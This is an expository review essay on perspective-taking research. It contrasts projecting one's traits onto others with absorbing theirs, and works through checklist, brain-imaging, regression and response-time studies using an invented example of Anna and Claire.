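# Projecting oneself onto others or absorbing their traits: two directions of perspective-taking

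## Two directions of overlap between self and other

Perspective-taking means imagining the world as another person sees it. Psychologists have studied it for decades, largely for its social benefits. *Self-Other Overlap and Its Relationship to Perspective Taking* (Myers, 2009) reviews many findings that people who take someone's perspective tend to like that person more and help them more readily. Perspective-taking can also change how alike the two people seem. People can attribute their own traits to the other person, or they can come to see the other person's traits in themselves. Which of these happens is a question about human judgment, but it now also arises for language models, which learn by predicting text written by a great many people.

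*Simulating Other People Changes the Self* (Meyer, Zhao and Tamir, 2019) gives the example of a friend, Claire, whom a romantic partner has just rejected. Someone imagining Claire's feelings, here called Anna, remembers how embarrassed she was when a partner left her last year and concludes that Claire must be embarrassed too. Anna has projected her own reaction onto Claire. But she also has Claire in mind while she remembers, and she thinks of Claire as rather thick-skinned. When Anna next looks back on her own breakup, it may seem less mortifying than it used to, because she has absorbed some of the toughness she attributes to Claire into her view of herself.

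Claire is the target, the person whose perspective Anna imagines or whose thoughts she guesses. Anna's self-concept is what she believes about her own traits, attitudes and past. In projection, which runs from self to other, Anna attributes her own traits or mental states to Claire. In absorption, which runs from other to self, she takes Claire's traits or attitudes into her self-concept. Absorption has older names, including "self-expansion" and "introjection", the term used in *On the Reduction of Self-Other Asymmetries* (Krueger, 2002).

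Anna could also guess at Claire's feelings without drawing on her own. If Claire is a surgeon, and Anna believes that surgeons are tough, she may infer that Claire will shrug the rejection off. This is stereotyping, or inferring a target's traits or mental states from beliefs about a group the target belongs to. It competes with projection as a way of filling in what Anna does not know, and it need not make the two women seem more alike.

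Self-other overlap is how closely descriptions of the self and the target match. Most of the difficulty in this literature arises because this definition does not distinguish between causes of the match.

### Why an overlap score cannot reveal direction

Suppose Anna rates how easily embarrassed she and Claire are on a 10-point scale. She gives herself an 8 and Claire a 4. Then she spends some time imagining Claire's situation and rates them both again.

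| | Anna's rating of herself | Anna's rating of Claire | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before imagining Claire | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| After projection only | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| After absorption only | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| After one point of each | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The gap halves in every case. A researcher who records only the gap can tell that the two descriptions have converged, but not which of them changed. Myers makes the same point using the most common measure of overlap, in which people choose among seven pairs of circles that range from separate to almost merged. One circle represents the self and the other represents the other person. The final picture is the same whether the "other" circle moves towards the "self" circle or the reverse.

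The circles also may not measure traits at all. Myers gave 132 undergraduates several standard measures of overlap. The circles clustered with questions about perceived similarity (how alike people believe they and the target are) and about how well "we" describes the pair, while comparisons of trait ratings formed a separate cluster. A participant who picks two nearly merged circles may only be reporting that she feels close to the target.

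To find the direction of overlap, a researcher needs Anna's ratings of herself and Claire before and after she takes Claire's perspective. The fall in Anna's self-rating measures absorption, and the rise in her rating of Claire measures projection, provided that nothing else changed either rating.

The order of the ratings matters too. Meyer and colleagues had participants rate themselves, then a target, then themselves again. Because the target is rated only once, any narrowing of the gap must come from a change in the self-rating, which makes this a good test for absorption. It doesn't test for projection, because participants may already have projected some of themselves onto the target when they rated it. Suppose Anna rates herself 8 and Claire 6, but would have given Claire a 4 if she had not consulted her own feelings. Anna then lowers her self-rating to 7. The recorded gap shrinks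 from 2 to 1, which reflects the one point of absorption but not the two points of projection.

An earlier rating of Claire would help only partly, because asking Anna for it already gets her thinking about Claire, quite possibly by drawing on how she sees herself. An unaffected baseline is therefore harder to get for the target than for the self. A comparison group that never tries to imagine the target's feelings gives some idea of what the ratings would otherwise have been.

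People also give slightly different answers when they rate themselves twice, even when nothing has happened in between. In their first experiment, Meyer and colleagues asked 185 participants how good or bad 42 remembered events had felt, and later asked again. Ratings shifted by an average of 4.00 points when participants had meanwhile imagined a similar friend in the same kind of event, and by 2.97 when they had imagined nobody. Much of the raw change is therefore ordinary variation, so evidence for absorption has to come from movement towards the imagined person in particular. To test for this, the researchers estimated how strongly each participant's later self-ratings were predicted by their earlier self-ratings and by their ratings of the imagined person.

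### Interference and learning

Absorption is easy to confuse with altercentric interference, a much briefer effect. In *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018) say this interference occurs when another agent's perspective affects a person's ability to report their own. In the reverse effect, egocentric interference, a person's own view makes it harder to report someone else's.

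The usual test is a dot-counting task. *Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars* (Blech, Lembcke and colleagues, 2025) used an online version. A participant sees the word "YOU", "HE" or "ROBOT", then a digit, then a picture of a room with a figure standing in the middle and up to three discs on the side walls. The participant has two seconds to press a key indicating whether the digit matches the number of discs visible from the point of view given by the word. On some trials the figure has its back to some of the discs and so "sees" fewer than the participant does. Participants answer more slowly on these trials, even when asked only about what they themselves see.

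Among 120 participants in the first experiment, this slowing had an effect size of 0.43 standard deviations with a human figure and 0.17 with a box-shaped robot on wheels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Egocentric interference was larger, at 0.71 and 0.99 respectively. The slowing occurred even with a crude robot, which weakens the case that participants are reading the figure's mind. Blech and colleagues lean towards the simpler explanation that the figure directs attention to one side of the room, as any pointing object might. Marshall and colleagues likewise found interference of similar size from a human figure and from an arrow. They still attribute the human figure's effect to perspective-taking and the arrow's to attention, an interpretation that is consistent with the similar effect sizes but not required by them.

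The question of direction does not depend on this dispute. On either account, the participant answers a little late or gets a trial wrong. Absorption requires a change in what sort of person someone believes they are, and nobody leaves the experiment with such a change. In *What influences perspective taking?*, Bukowski (2014) found that some participants on this kind of task gave priority to the other's viewpoint and some to their own. This difference does not show absorption either, because attending first to what others see is not a change in self-concept.

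Learning about the target differs from both projection and absorption. If Claire tells Anna that she cried all weekend, Anna may raise her rating of Claire from 4 to 6. The ratings then look the same as they would after projection, although Anna did not base her judgment on herself. If Anna learns instead that Claire laughed the whole thing off, the gap between Anna's ratings of herself and Claire widens. Anna's self-concept doesn't change in either case.

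Meyer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of imagining a target from the effect of receiving information about one. Participants rated their own memories, then judged how a stranger would have felt in the same situations. On half the trials they worked out the stranger's answer, and on the other half they saw an answer, supposedly the stranger's own, and clicked on it. Later self-ratings moved towards the answers participants had worked out, with the average gap falling from 10.46 to 8.91, but not towards those the experimenters had supplied, where the gap grew from 10.46 to 11.53.

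Some of that growth comes from the design. The experimenters placed each supplied answer at a set distance from the participant's first self-rating, so random variation in the second rating would tend to increase the distance. This could mask a small pull towards the supplied answers. Still, the contrast suggests that being told a fact about someone affects the self less than working it out.

People can also simply forget whom they were judging. Meyer and colleagues cite studies in which participants rated themselves and another person on different traits and later could not remember which traits they had rated for whom, especially when the other person resembled them. Anna might forget whether she had been asked how confident she was or how confident Claire was. She can make this mistake without thinking herself any more or less confident.

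### Imagining the other and imagining oneself in their place

"Take Claire's perspective" can mean two things. Anna can imagine how Claire feels, given what she knows of Claire, or she can imagine how she herself would feel in Claire's place. Experimenters call these imagine-other and imagine-self instructions, and usually compare them with a request to remain objective. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of such experiments. In Myers's version of the objective condition, participants watching an interview attended to the speaker's posture, mannerisms and tone of voice and tried not to get caught up in his feelings.

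Imagine-self instructions invite projection because they direct people's attention to their own reactions. If Anna imagines how she would feel in Claire's place, she learns about herself. To apply the answer to Claire, she has to assume that Claire would react the same way, and people make that assumption too readily. Lara and Rueda (2021), in *Virtual Reality Not for “Being Someone”*, describe this egocentric bias as the main weakness of imagining oneself in another's shoes, while imagining the other takes more mental flexibility because it means holding back one's own perspective. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* adds that the imagine-self perspective makes people's own attributes more salient, which makes those attributes easier to draw on when describing someone else.

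The evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't settle it. In two studies, with 57 and 115 participants, Myers, Laurent and Hodges (2014), in *Perspective taking instructions and self-other overlap*, found that imagine-self instructions produced more overlap than either imagine-other or objective instructions. But greater overlap could come from either direction, for the reason given in the table above. Studies of people caring for cancer patients are more relevant because they include the patient's own report. According to *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress*, caregivers who imagined the patient's feelings tended to rate symptoms closer to the patient's own ratings than caregivers who imagined themselves in the patient's position. However, according to the same paper, those studies measured accuracy poorly.

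People given imagine-other instructions tend to imagine themselves in the other's place as well. Myers asked one group of students to imagine how a researcher named Tom felt during an interview. On a 9-point scale, they later rated their effort to imagine Tom's feelings at 7.34 and their effort to imagine how they would feel as Tom at 6.81. The objective group rated both at about 4. Lara and Rueda make the stronger claim that people imagine themselves in the other's place by default. If they are right, using only imagine-other instructions in an experiment does not rule out projection.

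### What the evidence has to settle

Psychologists disagree about which direction occurs. Krueger concludes from a review that perceived similarity is mainly projection and that people are far less likely to take on others' attributes. Galinsky and colleagues claim that both directions occur. In *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* (2024), Skorinko, Laurent and colleagues also allow that perspective-takers may come to see the target as more "self-like" or themselves as more "target-like".

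If people both project themselves onto others and absorb others' traits, when each happens could depend on how alike the two people are, the instructions, and how much the imaginer already knows about the target. The table also exaggerates the size of absorption's effect. It shows absorption halving the gap, whereas in Meyer and colleagues' first experiment the gap between participants and a similar friend shrank by less than a fifth.

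The hardest question is whether one direction causes the other. *Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept* (Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that imagining other people changes the self because it calls up self-knowledge. Across four studies, the self-concept changed more when the imagining activated more self-knowledge. Projection also starts from self-knowledge, so the two directions may share a first step. After that step, one could still occur without the other. Anna might recall her own breakup, decide that Claire is nothing like her, and rate Claire a 4 without projecting at all, yet afterward remember the breakup as less embarrassing than she did that morning.

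## Trait-checklist and brain-imaging experiments: does the other person come to look like oneself?

If Anna projects herself onto Claire, she should see more of her own traits in Claire than if she had only observed her. Psychologists first looked for this effect in the adjectives people choose to describe a stranger, and later in brain activity.

### Counting shared adjectives

In a checklist experiment, a participant reads a long list of adjectives and marks the ones that describe her. A week or more later, often in what looks like an unrelated study, she watches a video of a stranger. Some participants get imagine-other or imagine-self instructions before watching, and others get instructions to stay objective. Everyone then uses the same list to describe the stranger.

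Davis, Conklin and colleagues (1996), in *Effect of perspective taking on the cognitive representation of persons*, used a list of 149 adjectives. Participants watched a stranger of their own sex. The female stranger was an actor playing "Lisa", a first-year student who gets mostly Cs, plays volleyball, has an after-school job and feels slightly isolated at college. Viewers therefore had some reason to choose unflattering adjectives as well as flattering ones.

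The researcher counts the adjectives that appear in both of a participant's descriptions and can turn this count into either of two percentages. Dividing it by the number of adjectives Anna marked for herself gives the self percentage, the share of her own traits that she also sees in Claire. Dividing it by the number she marked for Claire gives the target percentage, the share of Claire's traits that Anna had also claimed for herself. Suppose Anna marked 40 adjectives for herself:

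| | Adjectives marked for Claire | Shared with Anna | Self percentage | Target percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna observes Claire | 30 | 15 | 38% | 50% |
| Anna imagines Claire's feelings and swaps in her own traits | 30 | 20 | 50% | 67% |
| Anna imagines Claire's feelings and marks more adjectives of every kind | 40 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

According to Myers, several studies, including his own and those of Davis and colleagues, found that perspective-taking raised the self percentage but not the target percentage. He interprets this as projection, with the target becoming more "self-like". The timing partly supports him. Anna described herself only once, before she saw Claire, so any effect of the instructions on the overlap must have come through her description of Claire. For the same reason, neither percentage can detect absorption, even if Anna felt much more like Claire by the end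 of the video.

The pattern could also arise because participants described the target more fully. If the self percentage rises and the target percentage stays the same, participants must on average have marked more adjectives for the target, as in the bottom row of the table. Half of Anna's description of Claire still matches Anna, as it did when she only observed, but the description is longer and so includes more of Anna's traits along with more traits she lacks. Clear-cut projection would raise both percentages, as in the middle row. The target percentage may have risen by too little for these studies to detect, so the pattern doesn't rule out projection, but it is weaker evidence of projection than the rise in the self percentage alone would suggest.

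### What imagining the stranger changed

Davis and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, participants who had tried to take a stranger's perspective were more likely to give the stranger traits they had earlier claimed for themselves, especially positive ones. The second experiment produced the same result, again mainly for positive traits. It also added a group who took the stranger's perspective but had to do a distracting memory task as well. The distraction significantly reduced the overlap between the traits participants gave themselves and those they gave the stranger, for both positive and negative traits.

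The memory task bears on whether projection takes effort. Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000), in *Perspective-taking*, cite the task as evidence that it doesn't. They say distracted participants ascribed fewer traits to the stranger overall but still ascribed their own traits as before. Davis and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report that overlap fell, and their account is the one to trust. But the drop doesn't establish that projection takes effort. A distracted viewer probably forms a less detailed impression of the stranger and marks fewer adjectives of every kind, which would lower the self percentage whether or not she was using herself as a guide.

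Myers repeated the basic experiment with 118 students, the Lisa video and a shortened list of 114 adjectives. One group imagined how Lisa felt and the other tried to stay objective. Participants also rated themselves and Lisa on 16 attributes, and used measures such as the overlapping circles to report how close they felt to her. Perspective-taking had a large effect on felt closeness, about 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was about 0.6 on a combined score for positive adjectives and the 16 attributes. It was about 0.2 on negative and neutral adjectives, and not statistically significant.

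When Myers analyzed the components of the combined score separately, only the positive adjectives showed a significant effect. Ratings on the 16 attributes moved in the expected direction, but not significantly. This doesn't fit projection well, because the attributes include "shy" and "lonely" as well as "friendly", and someone who uses herself as a template for Lisa should rate Lisa as more like herself on all of them. Myers also describes an earlier experiment by Batson and colleagues (1997) that measured the same attributes. Perspective-takers in that experiment rated the target as slightly less like themselves than the comparison group did, though this difference wasn't significant either.

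In *Perspective Taking and Common Interest Generation to Promote Self-Like Characteristics*, an undergraduate project, Severson (2006) found no overall increase in overlap when the target was a less familiar kind of person. Severson showed 62 mostly white students an interview with Miguel, a 24-year-old Hispanic man who spoke English as a second language. Students who imagined themselves as Miguel gave him 29% of the adjectives they had marked for themselves, compared with 31% for objective observers and 28% for students who looked for things they had in common with him. Overlap differed significantly between the groups only on negative traits, where the objective observers showed the most. With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. One participant's comment, "he's foreign; he's obviously not like me", suggests that people may need to see some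 similarity before they project.

Galinsky and Moskowitz did find an effect across a social divide, in how people saw a whole group rather than one person. In their second experiment, 82 students rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 90 traits and then wrote a short essay about an elderly man in a photograph. Some took the man's perspective, some tried to suppress stereotypes and the rest did neither. After about 15 minutes of other questionnaires, included to make the tasks seem unrelated, the students rated "the elderly" on the same 90 traits.

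Excluding five traits stereotypical of old people, the average gap between a student's self-rating and rating of the elderly was 1.66 points for perspective-takers, 1.86 for those who suppressed stereotypes and 1.91 for the comparison group. Perspective-taking therefore reduced the gap by about an eighth relative to the comparison group. Students again rated themselves first, so the change must have been in how they saw the elderly.

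Perspective-takers also rated the elderly lower on stereotypic traits such as "weak" and "dull". This difference was no longer significant once Galinsky and Moskowitz statistically controlled for the gap between students' ratings of themselves and of the elderly. They propose that taking someone's perspective activates the self-concept, which then competes with the stereotype in making sense of the other person. The first part is plausible, because people report more thoughts about themselves when they imagine another's perspective than when they observe objectively. But students who had simply come to think better of old people would also rate them as less dull, and probably as more like themselves.

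### Projection or a flattering picture

Most people describe themselves in favorable terms, so anything that makes them think better of a stranger will tend to make the stranger seem more like them, even if they aren't thinking about their own traits.

Suppose a checklist contains 50 positive adjectives and Anna says 30 of them describe her. She then picks positive adjectives for Claire at random, without using herself as a guide. If she feels lukewarm about Claire and picks 20, about 12 will be among her own 30, which gives a self percentage of about 40% for positive traits. If she warms to Claire and picks 30, about 18 will be among her own, and the percentage rises to about 60%.

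This would explain why the checklist effect shows up mainly on positive traits. If the explanation is right, overlap on negative traits should fall, because people who like Claire will be reluctant to attribute their own faults to her. Severson's result for negative traits fits this prediction, although she did not separately compare the perspective-takers with the observers. Myers found a slight rise in his score for negative and neutral adjectives, which counts a little against the explanation. But the rise was small enough to be noise, and neutral adjectives contributed to it.

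Galinsky and Moskowitz found that the gap between how students described themselves and how they described the elderly shrank about as much on negative traits as on positive ones. They infer that the students had unintentionally applied their whole self-concept to the elderly, faults included. On a rating scale, though, simply thinking better of the elderly can produce the same result. Suppose Anna gives herself a 6 for kindness and a 2 for rudeness, and gives the elderly a 5 and a 3. If her opinion of the elderly improves, she may move them to a 6 and a 2, which closes the gap on both traits.

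Galinsky and Moskowitz tried to remove the influence of liking by adjusting statistically for how positive the students' essays were. After the adjustment, the effect of the instructions on overlap weakened and fell just short of significance (p = .078). They report that most of the overlap effects found by Davis and colleagues remained at least marginally significant after an adjustment for liking. So liking seems to account for some of the overlap but perhaps not all of it. I'd put limited weight on the remaining effect, because an adjustment removes only the liking that the measure captures, and two coders' opinions of an essay about one old man are a rough guide to what its writer thinks of old people in general.

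A better test looks at the good qualities that Anna does not claim for herself. If Anna is projecting, she should credit Claire with the good traits she sees in herself, but if she has merely warmed to Claire, she should credit her with the others too. Graeff (2019), in *Seeing You From Your Point of View*, ran a version of this test with 429 college students, who watched videos of seven people answering getting-to-know-you questions. Some students received perspective-taking instructions and some received none. Graeff then separated two ways a student's rating of a person in the videos could resemble the student. The rating could match the average person's profile, which is flattering and shared by most students, or it could match what was distinctive about that particular student. For instance, a student who is unusually trustworthy but not unusually talkative might see the same combination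 in the people in the videos.

The instructions did not increase this distinctive kind of similarity, but students who said they had tried or managed to take the targets' perspectives rated the targets more positively. The flattery explanation predicts both findings, and the sample was several times larger than those of Myers or Galinsky and Moskowitz. However, the comparison group was not told to stay objective, and many may have taken the targets' perspectives anyway, which would have hidden an effect. Students may also have tried harder with people they already liked, which would explain the link with positive ratings.

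Liking can also cause projection. Psychologists have shown this by making people like or dislike a stranger for reasons unrelated to the stranger's character. Participants rated themselves on 20 traits, then saw two neutral, computer-generated faces, one paired with words such as "love" and "friend" and the other with words such as "murder" and "war". They then rated each face's owner on the same traits. In a sample of 61, each additional point in a participant's self-rating went with a rating 0.23 points higher for the liked face and 0.15 points lower for the disliked one, after adjusting for how favorable each participant considered each trait. The difference between the faces was about as strong for unflattering traits as for flattering ones, so participants who admitted to a fault were readier to see it in someone they liked.

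The favorability of the traits still mattered in that line of research. When participants rated photographs of real people who were either smiling or straight-faced, adjusting for favorability cut the estimated effect of the smile on projection from 0.16 to 0.06.

None of those participants had taken the stranger's perspective. But perspective-taking often makes people like the target more, and if liking makes them project, the overlap on positive traits may reflect both flattery and real projection. Myers similarly suggests that feeling close to the target comes first and leads people to see their own positive traits in her. Researchers using a checklist could separate flattery from projection by reporting how many positive adjectives perspective-takers gave the target but had not marked for themselves.

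### Similar brain activity for self and other

Brain imaging might seem to avoid the problem of flattery, because it doesn't depend on which adjectives people choose. For *Taking Another Person's Perspective Increases Self-Referential Neural Processing* (2008), Ames, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 14 people using functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly by tracking blood oxygen.

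Before the scan, each participant saw photographs of two strangers and spent five minutes writing about how each would experience an everyday event, such as meeting a friend for lunch. For one stranger, participants imagined being that person and wrote mostly in the first person. For the other, they looked for clues about what the person might be like and wrote mostly in the third person. In the scanner, they judged how each stranger would respond to statements such as "enjoys playing video games". On half the trials, they gave their own responses instead.

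Ames and colleagues measured activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that tends to be more active when people think about themselves than when they think about others. Activity there was 0.64 standard deviations higher for the stranger whom participants had imagined being than for the other stranger. The researchers then located the region again using a separate task, in which participants judged how well adjectives described themselves or someone they knew of but had never met. The difference was nearly the same, at 0.66. This second check is useful because the researchers did not choose the region using the data on which they tested it, but the sample of fourteen people is still very small.

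Ames and colleagues suggest that people who adopt another's perspective think about that person using processes they normally reserve for introspection. Anna might be projecting, asking herself whether she enjoys video games and giving Claire the same answer. But she might also imagine, in the first person, being a Claire who is nothing like her, or the photograph might simply remind her of an essay full of "I" and "my". The overall level of activity in a brain region can suggest what kind of thinking is going on, but not whose traits it is about.

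The scans are equally compatible with absorption. If writing as Claire had changed how Anna saw herself, thinking about Claire and thinking about herself could also have produced similar activity. The participants' answers might have helped distinguish the two. If participants were projecting, their answers for the stranger they had imagined being should have been closer to their answers for themselves. Ames and colleagues do not report that comparison, and even a positive result could have reflected either projection or absorption, because participants answered for themselves after writing the essays. They would have needed to answer for themselves beforehand as well.

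Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from brain activity, that taking someone's perspective makes the self more distinct from the other person. Myers cites several such studies, in which perspective-taking increased activity in the parietal cortex, which neuroscientists associate with the sense of being the agent of one's own actions.

Lo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing*, found signs of both. Their 52 participants listened to an interview with Lin, a student who had lost both parents in an accident, and either imagined Lin's feelings or tried to stay detached. They then learned to associate one shape with themselves, another with Lin and a third with the interviewer, and judged whether pairs of shapes and names matched while the researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps.

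People usually respond faster to the shape that stands for them. This advantage was smaller among participants who had imagined Lin's feelings, which Lo and colleagues interpret as a merging of self and other. Yet in the same participants, the electrical response 500 to 700 milliseconds after the shapes appeared differed more between their own shape and Lin's, which the researchers interpret as a sharper distinction. The speed advantage also shrank just as much when the researchers compared participants' own shape with the interviewer's, so the change may have had little to do with Lin in particular. Because the shapes have no personality traits, the task can measure how sharply people separate themselves from Lin, but not whether Lin has come to seem more like them or they have come to feel more like Lin.

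## Judgment experiments on projection and stereotyping

The checklist experiments compared people's descriptions of a stranger only with their descriptions of themselves. When Anna guesses at Claire's feelings, she can also use other information. *Mind Perception* (Ames and Mason, 2012) lists the other person's situation, behavior, face and group memberships, alongside the guesser's own reactions. A researcher who wants to know how much Anna relies on herself should therefore also measure at least one of these other sources.

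Psychologists already knew that people project and stereotype, but had not specified when they do each. In *Inside the Mind Reader's Tool Kit*, Daniel Ames (2004; not the Ames who led the brain-imaging study) proposed that it depends on a first, general sense of similarity. People use themselves as a template when a target seems broadly like them, and rely more on their beliefs about the target's group when the target seems different.

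The proposal is about ambiguous behavior. If Claire says she is mortified, Anna has little to guess. Ames and Mason describe an experiment by Sagar and Schofield (1980) in which schoolchildren judged a boy who bumps into another boy in a hallway, either as a threat or in play. Both black and white children rated the act as meaner and more threatening when the boy who did the bumping was black. On Ames's model, a child who felt he had something in common with that boy would be more inclined to ask what he himself would have meant by it.

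### Measuring both at once

In Ames's method, a participant rates what the target thinks or feels on eight questions, then answers the same questions about herself and about the target's group, in an order that varies between studies. In the invented ratings below, Anna judges on a scale from 1 to 7 how well statements such as "wants to be left alone" would describe each person after a rejection.

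| Statements | Anna | Typical surgeon | Claire, if Anna relies mostly on herself | Claire, if Anna relies mostly on the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Weight on self** | | | .95 | .32 |
| **Weight on group** | | | .32 | .95 |

The weights come from a multiple regression, which finds the combination of Anna's self-ratings and surgeon ratings that best predicts her ratings of Claire. The weight on the self-ratings measures projection, and the weight on the surgeon ratings measures stereotyping. A weight of .95 on the self-ratings means that when Anna's rating of herself goes up by one standard deviation and her rating of surgeons stays the same, her rating of Claire goes up by .95 standard deviations.

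Only statements 3 to 6 help to separate projection from stereotyping. On the others, Anna expects surgeons to react exactly as she would, so a match with Claire could come from either. Real participants' answers are also much less tidy than these, and eight ratings are very few for estimating two weights. One person's scores are therefore unreliable, and it is more useful to compare group averages.

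### Ames's three studies

Ames ran three studies, with 74, 102 and 71 students, and manipulated similarity in each. In one manipulation, some participants wrote down how they resembled the target and others wrote down how they differed from the target. Ames reports support for the model in all three studies.

In the second study, participants relied on themselves much more when judging a target who seemed similar (average projection weight .42) than one who seemed dissimilar (.08). They also appeared to stereotype the similar target less (.18 versus .36), but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .07).

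In the first study, participants rated the target before rating themselves, so any absorption would have brought their self-ratings closer to their ratings of the target. This would have looked like projection in the regression. Meyer and colleagues measured only small shifts, so absorption is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the first study can't rule it out.

Participants in the second study rated themselves first, which avoids the problem. This order may have made projection look more common than it is in ordinary life, since participants had just written down how they would feel and could reuse those eight answers. But this was true in both conditions, so it can't explain why the weight was .42 in one and .08 in the other.

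Ames also found that participants with higher projection weights had lower stereotyping weights. The correlations were −.69 and −.55, which makes it look as though people pick up one tool and put down the other. Some of this may be arithmetic. The two weights are

$$b_{\text{self}} = \frac{r_{CA} - r_{CS}\,r_{AS}}{1 - r_{AS}^2} \qquad b_{\text{group}} = \frac{r_{CS} - r_{CA}\,r_{AS}}{1 - r_{AS}^2}$$

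where $r_{CA}$ is the correlation between Anna's ratings of Claire and of herself, $r_{CS}$ the correlation between her ratings of Claire and of surgeons, and $r_{AS}$ the correlation between her ratings of herself and of surgeons. If all three are .6, both weights are .38. Now let Anna's ratings of Claire match her self-ratings slightly better, so that $r_{CA}$ becomes .7, and leave the rest alone. The projection weight rises to .53 and the stereotyping weight drops to .28, although Anna's picture of Claire resembles her picture of surgeons exactly as much as before.

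Random error also produces a negative correlation between the projection and stereotyping weights. When self-ratings and group ratings correlate at .6, chance errors in the two weights correlate at −.6. People who all relied on the same mixture of projection and stereotyping would then still seem to divide into projectors and stereotypers. How much of Ames's correlations of −.69 and −.55 arose this way depends on how closely participants' ratings of themselves matched their ratings of the group. If they matched closely, the second study's two results are also less independent than they look, because anything that raises the projection weight tends to lower the stereotyping weight.

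Self and target can also match because both match everyone else, a problem Graeff dealt with by looking for distinctive similarity. Ames and Mason describe Karniol's theory that people start with a default idea of what anyone would think or feel in a situation, then adjust it for themselves and for particular others. If Anna applies the same default to herself and to Claire, her projection weight will be positive even though she never consulted her own feelings. Her ratings of surgeons would correct for this only to the extent that she thinks surgeons are like people in general.

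This shared default should affect similar and dissimilar targets about equally, so it barely weakens Ames's comparison between them. But it makes any single positive weight hard to interpret.

### Replications that found projection everywhere

*Strategies for the inference of mental states* (Ishii and Takezawa, 2017) reports four replications of Ames's work. In all four, participants projected consistently, regardless of how similar they thought the target was to them. This is direct evidence against Ames's model, and more evidence than Ames had for it.

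Similarity could still matter despite the four results. If the scenarios had fairly obvious answers, most participants would have given those answers for themselves and for any target, and the projection weights would have been high throughout. Listing a few differences from a stranger may also not make the stranger feel foreign enough, because someone with different taste in music, for example, is still a student.

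The comparison people make may also matter. Ames, Mor and Toma (2013), in *The Double-Edge of Similarity and Difference Mindsets*, prompted participants to look for either similarities or differences. Looking for differences led to less projection and more stereotyping when participants had themselves in mind, as the 2004 model predicts. The effect reversed when they had the target's group in mind, presumably because they noticed how the target differed from the group. A replication that drew slightly more attention to the group than the original did could therefore weaken or reverse the effect. This explanation would preserve the model but make it much harder to predict what people will do outside the laboratory.

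In *大学生の類似性認知が障害者の心的状態の推測方略の移行に与える影響*, Fujimura (2020) tried to shift Japanese students from stereotyping to projection when they judged a physically disabled person. The 179 students read a description of the person, and about half of them wrote down two things they had in common with that person. All the students then rated how the person, they themselves and a typical physically disabled person would feel in a situation.

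Fujimura used a simpler measure than Ames did, the average squared gap between two sets of ratings, so a low score means a close match. The gap between ratings of the target and of the self was 1.18 for students who had listed similarities and 1.25 for those who had not. The gap between ratings of the target and of the typical disabled person was 2.30 in both groups. Students judged the target to be more like themselves than like the stereotype, and listing similarities made no difference.

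Fujimura had expected stereotyping from the students who listed nothing, because students in an earlier study of hers had stereotyped similar and dissimilar targets alike. She suspects that the new sample was unusual. Nearly all the students were women on childcare courses, and most had met disabled people on placements or in class. The questionnaire's wording may also have contributed, because students read that society holds particular stereotypes about disabled people before they were asked how a typical disabled person would answer. They could describe such a stereotype without believing it, and would then have had no reason to apply it to the target.

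The failed replications come from Japan, but inconsistencies among the Japanese results make culture a doubtful explanation for the conflict with Ames. Besides Fujimura's two opposite findings, Yoshihara (2024), in *社会的投射（Social Projection）と意見の参照妥当性との関連の検討*, found only limited projection when 51 students estimated the opinions of office workers at IT companies. On topics that concerned office workers, the more the students valued the workers' opinions, the more they projected onto them. A general Japanese habit of projecting onto everyone would not produce these results. Running the same scenarios in both countries would test the role of culture better than comparing studies that differ in targets, questions and scoring.

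### What response times add

Two people can reach identical ratings through different thought processes, so psychologists have also measured how long the ratings take. Ames timed answers in the third study for this reason. Ishii, Takezawa and Tateno (2014), in *Self-projection as anchoring-and-adjustment processes*, reasoned that people who project start with their own answer and adjust it if they think the other person differs. Because adjusting takes time, people should be slower when the answer they attribute to the other person differs from their own.

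In three experiments on preferences, participants slowed in this way when judging someone similar to them but not someone dissimilar. In *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*, Tamir and Mitchell (2013) tested attitudes the same way. They calculated the difference between each participant's answers for self and other on every item, and bigger differences went with slower answers only for similar targets.

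Ishii and Takezawa found support for Ames's model in response times in 2014 and evidence against it in ratings in 2017. The shared default could reconcile the two. A student might give a dissimilar target her own answer because she thinks most people would give it, and her ratings would then look like projection without the delay that comes from adjusting. This is a guess, and the experiments also asked about different things. Surprise could also explain the delay, because people expect to agree with someone similar and may hesitate over a disagreement whether or not they started from their own answer.

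### Groups and perceived similarity

There is far more evidence on group membership than on Ames's similarity manipulation. *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (Robbins and Krueger, 2005) is a meta-analysis of 48 studies on how closely people's descriptions of themselves match their descriptions of groups they belong to (ingroups) and groups they don't (outgroups). The average correlation was .46 for ingroups and .13 for outgroups, so self-descriptions account for about a fifth of the variation in how people describe their own group and less than 2% of the variation in how they describe another.

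These are correlations, so they leave open whether people project from themselves to groups or the reverse, as Riketta and Sacramento (2008) point out about one such study in *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'*. A nurse may describe herself and nurses in similar terms because she has spent twenty years becoming what she thinks a nurse should be. That absorption would have happened long before the experiment, so asking her to describe herself first would not remove it.

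Groups invented for an experiment are more informative, because participants have had no time to absorb traits from them or learn stereotypes about them. Robbins and Krueger found that people project onto invented ingroups even more strongly than onto real ones. They also found that it made no discernible difference whether people rated themselves or the group first. That makes the order of ratings in Ames's first study somewhat less worrying, although people may absorb more from a vivid individual than from a group.

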